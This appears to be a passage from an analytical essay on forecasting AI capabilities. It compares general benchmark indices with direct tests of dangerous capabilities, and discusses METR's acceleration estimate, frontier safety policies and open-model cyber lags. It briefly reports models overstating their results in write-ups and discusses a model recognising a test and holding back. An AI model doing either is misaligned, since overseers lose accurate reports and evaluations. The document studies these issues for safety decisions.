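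Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes sense because a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for the trend would make its safety decision too late. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision against any measurement.

### METR's independent assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment for the work.

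METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That baseline period starts just before the 2024 bend, so the arrival of reasoning models alone can't explain the speedup.

The main published evidence is the slope of the AECI, which METR estimated at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

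A third possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In November 2025, its best model was about four points behind the frontier trend on the public index. If the company's normal pace was 14 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would add about 13 extra points over a year, and closing the gap would account for nearly a third of them. Catching up is usually easier than pushing the frontier forward because competitors have already shown which methods work, so some of this speed-up may not last.

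METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not. On those figures, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the baseline (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and AI would raise it to 1.9. AI alone would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling but surely a substantial part of one.

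Nobody outside the company can check the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence that progress had sped up therefore came from the index, while the case that AI caused the speedup relied mostly on direct evidence from inside the company.

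### How much faster must the researchers be?

A doubled index would mean that AI had sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
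2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the labour multiplies progress only by √2, so labour must speed up by the square of the required gain, or roughly 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further over time. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

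Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to that guess. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The same reasoning shows how weakly an index responds at first. If algorithms and compute each normally supply half of progress, and L is how many times faster researchers work, then, ignoring the third step,

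pace of progress = 0.5 + 0.5 × √L

| Speed-up of researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times |

An acceleration of 1.2 times would be too small to distinguish from noise in any index, so researchers could be working twice as fast without anyone seeing a bend in the index's trend. These numbers depend on a very simple model, and its assumption that labour and experiments matter equally is little more than a convenient guess. But the general point holds as long as research also needs things that AI doesn't speed up.

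### Measuring research ability directly

Direct measures assess the research work itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside companies. One benchmark it discusses, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Reproducing results is necessary for original research but far from sufficient.

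*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed real research tasks without help. In October 2026, they did so for an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Suppose for simplicity that all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks and that delegating them took no time. People would have had 77% of the work left in March and 54% in October, so they could have worked 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast. By the formula above, progress would have been 1.07 times its normal pace in March and 1.18 times in October. An index would therefore barely have registered the change, although the share of completed tasks doubled.

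That calculation leaves out agents' partial help on tasks they can't finish, and the experiments that nobody would have had time to run without them. The 46% is also hard to interpret because staff choose which tasks to hand over. The figures understate the gain if staff delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

Counts of output have a different weakness, because output can grow faster than useful work. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merge about eight times as much code a day as before. Kwa tried to infer researchers' overall speed-up from that figure, but a discussion of the attempt shows that the result depends heavily on bottlenecks. If half of the work isn't coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the number of finished projects.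 In that case, much of the extra code adds little. One commenter describes a similar pattern in product development, where colleagues test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the company's survey of how staff used models provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

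Tests of original research have given much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Fable 5 had set the record on the public index in June, so a model can have a very high general score and still fail almost completely at this task.

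The test covers only one task, and it can't be reused for long. Two newer models did better without fully solving it, but they had already learned the human method in training. Each such test needs a discovery too recent to be in the models' training data.

METR found a similar gap in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index made up mostly of automatically checked tests would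 miss this weakness in judgment, which may be the main limit on research once coding takes little effort.

### Which gives the earlier warning?

The answer depends on which of Anthropic's two conditions is the concern. If it is a model that can replace researchers altogether, tests of original research should give the earliest warning. Testers can run them on a new model before anyone relies on it, and failure is evidence that the model lacks this ability. The results from Epoch AI and METR suggest that the models tested were well short of it.

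The same tests could be falsely reassuring, because the pace could double even if AI can't do original research by itself. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held AI responsible for most of the acceleration, yet found in the same assessment that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

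The share of real tasks that agents complete is probably the best early signal that progress has doubled in pace, because it changes while the research is under way. Suppose that AI doubles the pace of a company's progress from 1 January. The company's task records could show a change within weeks. The first model to benefit might finish training in May, when the company can add it to an internal index, and reach the public in July. A public index would need another two or three months of releases to show faster progress, so the change would appear there in September or October. These dates are invented, but the signals would be unlikely to appear in a different order.

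The index still adds to the earlier signals, because only a measure of the models themselves can show whether they are improving faster. A company can complete more tasks and merge more code without making better models any sooner if experiments or good ideas are the bottleneck. A rise in completed tasks is therefore a reason to expect a bend in the index, but if none appears within a year or so, the tasks were probably not what was holding progress back.

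## Which forecast is easier to understand and check?

Suppose one forecaster predicts that the Epoch Capabilities Index will reach 185 by the end of 2027. Another predicts that by then a model will succeed in half its attempts at a new simulated attack that no model can complete today. The second forecast is clearer in most respects, but readers can misunderstand both.

### What would 185 mean?

An index value is meaningful only in comparison with others. A score of 185 is 35 points above GPT-5 and 11 above Claude Fable 5.2, the record holder in November 2026. At 14.2 points a year, the top score would reach 185 by August 2027. Epoch AI's September trend line, which Fable 5.2 scored above, doesn't reach 185 until January 2028.

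To make index values more concrete, Epoch AI converts them into expected scores on individual benchmarks. The difficulties and slopes in its methodology give these results:

| Index value | ARC-AGI (puzzles) | WeirdML (machine-learning code) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 174 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 185 | almost 100% | 96% |

The table shows a large difference between 150 and 174 but hardly any between 174 and 185. Harder benchmarks would better separate 174 from 185, but their difficulty is less certain because few models do well on them.

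An expected score is also only an average. In the data from the index's launch, seven models with values between 136.2 and 136.9 scored anywhere from 22% to 51% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have mostly done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores predict, although the mathematics gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The software or mathematics ability implied by a score of 185 would therefore depend partly on which company's model reached it.

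Another way to give the numbers meaning is to put people on the same scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places several groups on it, from crowd workers to Fields medallists. The main analysis leaves out 8 of 38 benchmarks because what is hard for people differs too much from what is hard for models. Laura Domenech, one of the researchers, warns that a model at "Domain Expert level" on benchmarks can't necessarily replace experts at work.

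### Are all index points equal?

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so in theory a gain from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. Gregory Lewis disputed this in August 2026 in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, where each extra degree is the same amount of warming.

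A test score has to reflect skill at the test, and that skill has to reflect the ability people care about. These two links can be loose if the goal is only to rank people, since whoever scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. Comparing the sizes of gaps in ability requires both links to be almost exact. Lewis gives the example of football, where running speed has a good scale and helps players, but someone who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

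The index's S-shaped curve determines the size of each step. To keep the framework as simple as possible, Ho and colleagues assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability over most of a benchmark's range. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. The scores don't prove that the second rise is twice as large an improvement in ability.

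Fixing the values of two models doesn't solve the problem. If every distance above 150 were doubled, 174 would become 198 and 185 would become 220. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would stay at 130, GPT-5 would stay at 150, and every model would keep its rank. With the benchmark curves redrawn to match, the new scale would predict every score just as well as the old one, but progress since GPT-5 would look twice as fast. The original scale is preferable only if all benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts.

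People's impressions of the models don't confirm the scale either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less striking, or that their estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps simply come from the modelling assumptions.

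Claims about acceleration are especially vulnerable to this argument. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. Lewis suggests that these benchmarks skewed the index towards those models' strengths and exaggerated the 2024 speed-up. METR's time horizon could have a similar fault, because its trend bends at about the point where models finish the very short tasks and move on to a different set of longer ones. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive because a real acceleration could look the same, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before is open to the same doubt.

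### What the argument leaves standing

Lewis found that replacing the index values with the models' ranks changes little, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. Errors in the tests also tend to have little effect on rankings. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their order broadly the same.

Stretching the scale also wouldn't change predictions of other measurements. A forecaster who converts index points into a time horizon in hours needs a stable relationship between the two, but doesn't need every point to represent the same gain in ability. On the stretched scale, each point above 150 would correspond to half as many doublings of the time horizon, but the frontier would gain twice as many points a year, so the forecast in hours would be the same.

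Lewis also concedes that some scales are worse than others. Capability is surely closer to linear in the index than in the index raised to the 250th power. So the forecast of 185 is a meaningful prediction that a model will beat today's best on a broad set of tests, and it implies rough scores on those tests. Readers can't tell from it how much more capable the model will be.

### Checking an index forecast

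Checking whether the index has reached 185 takes more than reading a number off a website, because old models' scores change. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's September data, the same models scored 162.5 and 161.7. A forecast that some model would reach 162 by the end of June would have looked wrong in June and right in September, because Claude Fable 5 was already out in June and its score later rose above 162.

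Some revisions are larger. Kimi K2's value rose from 134.9 in the launch data to 140.6 in September 2026, a difference equal to almost five months of frontier progress. The September score's 90% interval starts at 137.4, above the original value. New benchmarks are one cause of such changes, and Bogaart and colleagues report that seven were added to the index in a single batch in July.

Epoch AI has also said that it may reconsider the two models that fix the scale. Manifold has a market on the highest index score of 2026, and traders at one point gave a 7% chance to a score of 185 or more. The market uses Epoch AI's latest official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by predicting a lead over a named model, such as 11 points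 over Claude Fable 5.2 on the same version of the index.

Outsiders can check the calculation unusually well. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code, and Epoch AI publishes logs of the models' answers for the tests it runs itself. Sceptics can leave out a benchmark they distrust and recalculate the index. Nobody outside Anthropic can do that for the AECI, which relies mostly on private tests.

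### Do the scores measure the right thing?

A correctly calculated score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that roughly half of the benchmarks it reviewed test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, agreed definition. Only half came with an argument that they measure what they should. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists poor construct validity and gamed results among the systemic flaws of AI testing.

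Combining many tests should cancel out some of their individual faults, but the combined score may still not measure an ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied a standard factor analysis to models' results on 19 sets of reasoning tasks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (R² = 0.47), and Kearns concludes that it is largely a proxy for model size.

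Kearns then included size explicitly and replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same result, so the choice of curve seems to have mattered more than size. This supports Lewis's point about how much these methods depend on the assumed curve.

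It is less clear that the new model predicts better. Kearns left out one set of tasks at a time, estimated abilities from the others, and used them to predict the highest scores on the missing set. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 using abilities from principal component analysis. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set of tasks.

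### Four axes instead of one

The researchers who placed people on the index later tried four skill axes. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score near chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single axis can't fit both. In the new version, each model or group of people has a score on each axis, and each benchmark has its own weights for the four axes. The researchers named the resulting axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering, which consists mainly of old tests.

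The four-axis model beat the single-axis model by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on a logarithmic measure of how accurately each predicted scores left out of the fit. The improvement is very clear, but we can't tell from the total how many percentage points closer a typical prediction was. Some of the gain presumably came from describing people better, which doesn't help forecast AI. The left-out scores came from throughout the data, not just from the newest models, so the test doesn't show that four axes predict future models better.

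Extra axes also need data that don't exist yet. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis and that new releases in a model family usually improve. Even then, 4 of 10 fits placed the human groups differently. As a result, the dates when models would overtake those groups shifted by months or years.

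The science axis comes closest to measuring a dangerous capability, because it relies heavily on questions about knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. On the chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and human experts scored 43%. The researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than ability to do science. A forecast of this axis would be more relevant to biological danger than a forecast of a general score, but it wouldn't predict what a novice could do in a laboratory.

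### A concrete event can mislead too

The forecast "A model will complete this simulated attack in half its attempts" needs no conversion to be understood, and anyone with the test report can check it. But some of the AI Security Institute's tests use ten attempts, which can easily give the wrong answer. A model with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of completing fewer than five, and one with a true rate of 30% has a 15% chance of completing at least five.

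The forecast also has to specify a budget, because computing power affects scores and some models cost more to run than others. *AI #172* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 performed about equally well on one benchmark for agents, but Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task and GPT-5.5 about $3.80. Settings can change scores even on simple tests. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, depending on the configuration.

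Although time horizons are in hours, they are a less natural scale than they look. Lewis points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. If equal numbers of minutes were equal improvements, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured at 80% success, it would have been only 40% as large as all earlier progress. A logarithmic scale avoids both comparisons, but it requires readers to think in doublings, which are hardly more intuitive than index points.

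METR's method fits one curve to short and long tasks together, so a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model succeeds at more short tasks. If someone edits METR's data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it passes 50% at a shorter task length.

The horizons also depend on whose times are used to measure the tasks. On tasks from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it hired. If the same ratio held for every task, using the engineers' times would cut every horizon to a tenth but leave the doubling time unchanged.

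### "Substantially assist a novice"

The wording of a capability threshold can be harder to interpret than any of these numbers. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can "substantially assist a novice" in making a biological weapon. A novice could be a member of the public, a biology undergraduate or a chemist with a doctorate. Assistance could mean better answers, a better written plan or more success in the laboratory. Models from about the same period helped novices score five times as high on virology questions, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial couldn't establish that they helped at all. Depending on how the threshold is read, those models had either clearly crossed it or not been shown to reach it.

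"Substantially" is no clearer. Raising a success rate from 1% to 3% is a larger proportional gain than raising it from 40% to 60%, but a much smaller one in percentage points. The word also doesn't specify which earlier model to compare against. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold.

A commenter on Lewis's essay, who is organising a panel to assess AI capability, admits that threshold definitions carry the same validity risk, "just moved one level up". A forecaster can reduce the vagueness by predicting, for example, that in a randomised laboratory trial, novices with a model will succeed at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. Others could check that forecast if someone paid for the trial. But the trial would test only part of the danger that the threshold is meant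 to cover.

### How each measure can be distorted

High scores on general benchmarks attract customers, which gives companies a reason to train towards them and makes an index more likely to overstate general capability. Company-run tests of dangerous capabilities are more likely to understate the danger, because high scores can bring scrutiny and expensive safeguards, so companies have a reason to test less thoroughly or publish less.

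Training towards a test also affects the two kinds of measure differently. Extra training on competition mathematics can raise an index without making a model much more dangerous, but training on many simulated networks probably makes it better at attacking networks, at least similar ones. Some of the increase in danger is therefore real, although the model may do less well elsewhere than its score suggests.

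Keeping tests secret makes them harder to train for, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. This is a bigger problem for direct measures, because both models and criminals could practise on a published attack simulation. Most people therefore have to trust the testers' report, whereas anyone can rerun at least the public parts of an index. Letting a second organisation repeat a few of the attempts would provide some independent confirmation without publishing the simulated network.

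A model can also do worse in a test than in real use, either because of a poor set-up or because it recognises the test and holds back. If that happens in a simulated attack, the forecast event will appear not to have occurred. An index of 59 benchmarks would hardly change if a model underperformed only on the two hacking tests, so the index is useful as a check. If models with similar general scores complete the attack in half their attempts and a new one never does, testers have a reason to look for an explanation before they call it safe. The new model may really be bad at hacking, perhaps because its developer removed hacking material from the training data. The check fails if a model holds back on everything, because its general score will be too low as well.

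## Which forecast is more useful for decisions?

A forecast can be accurate and easy to check without helping anyone decide what to do. How useful it is depends on the decision, and four kinds come up repeatedly in AI safety:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| When to run expensive tests | Developers and testing institutes | Whether a model is much more capable than the last one they tested |
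| When to have a safeguard ready | Developers | The chance that a model will cross a particular threshold by a given date |
| Whom to warn | Security agencies | Which attacks will get easier, for whom and when |
| Whether to slow development as a whole | Developers and governments | How fast models are improving overall, including in ways that nobody tests |

General measures suit the decisions in the top and bottom rows, because neither is about one particular danger. The decisions in the middle two rows require a forecast of a specific capability, although a forecaster could derive that forecast from an index.

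### A safeguard that takes six months

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that can complete 40-hour hacking tasks until it has a filter against hacking requests. The filter takes six months to build. Once it is running, it costs $1 million a month in staff time and business lost from blocking legitimate customers. If a model crosses the threshold before the filter is ready, the developer has to delay the release and loses $9 million a month in sales.

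The developer can start building now or wait a month. Let p be the probability that a model will cross the threshold within six months, before a filter started today would be ready. If that happens, waiting will have cost an extra $9 million. Otherwise, waiting saves $1 million by avoiding a month of running a filter that nobody needs yet. The developer should start now if

p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1

which means p above 10%. In general, the cut-off is the cost of being a month early divided by the sum of the costs of being a month early and a month late.

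Now suppose an index forecaster and a direct forecaster both expect the crossing in 12 months. A developer who looked only at that date would start building in six months. But the forecasts also have errors. In the earlier invented case, the typical error was 0.9 doublings of the time horizon for an index conversion fitted to 20 models, and 1.6 doublings for a trend through five hacking results. At 4.3 months per doubling, these are errors of 3.9 and 6.9 months. If they follow a bell curve, the results are:

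| Forecast | Chance of crossing within six months | Expected cost of waiting a month | Expected saving from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index-derived | 6% | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Direct | 19% | $1.7 million | $0.8 million |

The developer can wait about a month if it uses the index-derived forecast, but it should start immediately if it uses the direct forecast, which is less precise and so leaves more chance of an early crossing.

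The extra precision of the index is worth only about $0.4 million here, and relying on it is risky. If hacking ability has moved five months ahead of the level predicted from the index, as it may have done with Mythos Preview, the expected crossing is seven months away and the chance of a crossing within six months is 40%. Waiting a month would then lose about $3 million on average. The developer should therefore wait only if it puts the chance of such a shift below about 12%, and few developers could be that confident given the record so far.

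The costs can also make the choice of forecast irrelevant. If being late cost $99 million a month, perhaps because the developer would release the model anyway and people would get hurt, the cut-off would fall to 1%. Both forecasts are above that, so the developer should start building now. Paying for a better forecast would probably waste money, because forecasts are worth most when the probability is close to the cut-off.

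### General measures as triggers

Tests of dangerous capabilities can be slow and expensive. No developer could repeat Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial for every model. Developers can use a cheap general measure to decide when such a test is worth running. It makes sense to set the threshold for testing low, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a missed alarm could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

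METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the frontier. A company that adopts it can skip the expensive tests as long as its models meet three conditions:

- They stay below a "General Capability Threshold", a list of scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The company fills in the scores, which should be below those of the best models of early 2024.
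- They stay below "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" on cheap tests related to particular dangers. One example is a set of questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57%.
- The company has not trained them specially on chemical or biological data.

A model that reaches any one threshold on the general list has to take the expensive tests. This is more cautious than a limit on an index score, where a weak result in mathematics could offset a strong one in programming. The condition on biological data covers models such as Evo, which general tests can't measure.

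The early-2024 reference point is now very old, and many small models would exceed it. This isn't a fault in the template, because a model doesn't become safer when its competitors improve, and people have used the models of that period widely enough to have a fair idea of how dangerous they are.

Once a model fails any of the conditions, the company has to test it thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. It then repeats the tests at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

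Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a similar rule. Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed this way, which meant four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other post-training improvements. If Anthropic couldn't show through the assessment that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. This default puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems appropriate given the harm that acting too late could cause.

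A trigger based on effective compute adjusts to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in

ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and quadruples every 3.8 months, so the tests come twice as often. Developers can also estimate effective compute before they train a model, when no benchmark scores are available, which gives them time to recruit testers.

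Effective compute is weak as a measure because it captures little of the improvement from post-training. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar months because it had no better way to measure them. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, post-training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o with far less than a fourfold increase in compute, so a compute trigger could miss gains of that size.

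The third version of Anthropic's policy, introduced in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports instead. AiNews reports that Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they could cause harm and which protections are in place, and gives an overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice.

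A fixed reporting schedule is simple, and nobody can manipulate it. But the frontier usually gains 14 points a year on the Epoch index, which is 3.5 to 7 points in three to six months, or 7 to 14 if progress doubles in speed. A sensible compromise would be to keep the schedule as a minimum and bring the next report forward whenever a general measure rises by more than a set amount.

### Which safeguard to build

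A general trigger can't tell a developer what to do after the alarm. Different dangers call for different protections, as these thresholds and planned responses from Anthropic's 2026 policy illustrate:

| Capability | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Filters on the model's answers, exemptions for vetted users, protection against theft of the model |
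| Replacing the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design new weapons of this kind | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Carrying out sabotage in places that rely heavily on AI | Monitoring of the models, and public reports on their abilities and tendencies |

The policy also sets a threshold for automated AI research, with its own security and monitoring plans. An index could rise ten points whether a model crossed all of these thresholds or none. If the developer responded to the rise by improving its filter for virology questions, that change would do nothing to prevent sabotage.

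However, some protections help against several dangers. Securing a model's weights is one example, because a thief who has the weights can remove any filter. METR's template requires protection against theft for both biological weapons and automated AI research, at a higher level for the latter. A forecast of rapid general progress is therefore a good reason to invest in security early, before anyone knows which danger will arrive first.

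GovAI counts 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold specifically for cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for dangers including biological misuse and cyberattacks. Forecasters who want to inform these companies' decisions should predict when models will reach those levels.

But companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for helping people who have basic training barely changed between its 2025 and 2026 policies. The next level up changed considerably, from substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to replacing rare specialists. A 2025 forecast of when a model would reach that level no longer matches any threshold in the policy. The 2025 policy also set no threshold for cyberattacks, because Anthropic wasn't yet sure where it should be. Forecasters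 therefore had none to predict less than a year before the company announced Mythos Preview.

The European Union asks companies for an explicit forecast. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, which they have to define by measurable capabilities. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies, but signatories have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

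The Code thus calls for a forecast of a specific danger but lets companies derive it from an index. A probability distribution would be much more useful than a single date. In the filter example, both forecasters gave the same central date, and only the distributions showed that one forecast warranted immediate action.

### Whom to warn, and how soon

Organisations that might be attacked need to know what kind of attack to prepare for and how long they have. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* is written for such readers and covers the period to 2028. The agency's forecast of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years gives them a type of target and a deadline. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considered China the best equipped to carry one out. AsiaOne's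 *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacks could include AI-powered malware for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and that the agency blamed vulnerabilities organisations had tolerated for too long.

A water company can act on this forecast by listing the old systems it has been meaning to replace and scheduling the work for the next two years. It could not work out which systems to replace, or even that it was a likely target, from a forecast that the Epoch index will reach 185 by the end of 2027.

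NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. British intelligence analysts use a common scale on which "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. If the NCSC uses the phrase that way, defenders have a usable probability and a clear priority, which is to fix known problems faster.

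Two years is a long window, though, and defenders also need to know about changes within it. One useful measure is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Developers of closed models can monitor users and ban attackers, but nobody can do that once a model's weights are public. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model acquires a dangerous skill.

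AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer simulated networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lags may be somewhat shorter.

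The lag on the general index is similar, at four or five months. Kimi K3's score of 157 is close to that of GPT-5.4, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed 157 in early February 2026, about five months before Kimi K3's release. This estimate is based on only one model, and the real lag is longer if its developer tuned it to popular benchmarks.

Suppose a closed model acquires a new hacking skill today. A defender who relied on the index would set one deadline, four or five months away, for every precaution. With the cyber results, the defender could divide the work:

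- In the first four months, patch known flaws and take unnecessary systems off the internet, because open models seem to catch up soonest on individual hacking skills.
- In the following three months, separate parts of the network from each other and practise detecting intruders, because open models take longer to match closed ones at sustained attacks.

The division matters most to organisations that can't do everything at once. If nobody has measured the lag for a particular danger, such as help with laboratory work, the general lag may be the best available guess.

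The cyber lag has produced a forecast that was slightly late but good enough to plan with. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months pointed to an open model doing so between August and November. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of July, also finished it, though in only one of ten attempts. AISI announced a success on Zero Energy on 1 December, and the same lag would put an open model's success there between April and July 2027. However, AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps of spring 2026.

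Cost may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one of 70 independent attempts would succeed about three-quarters of the time. A defender who considered only the months of lag could be prepared for a few skilled attacks but not for many cheap ones.

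### Whether to slow everything down

A general measure is best suited to deciding whether to slow AI development as a whole, because a slowdown is meant to guard against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. In November and December 2026, researchers at the leading companies argued publicly about which measure to use.

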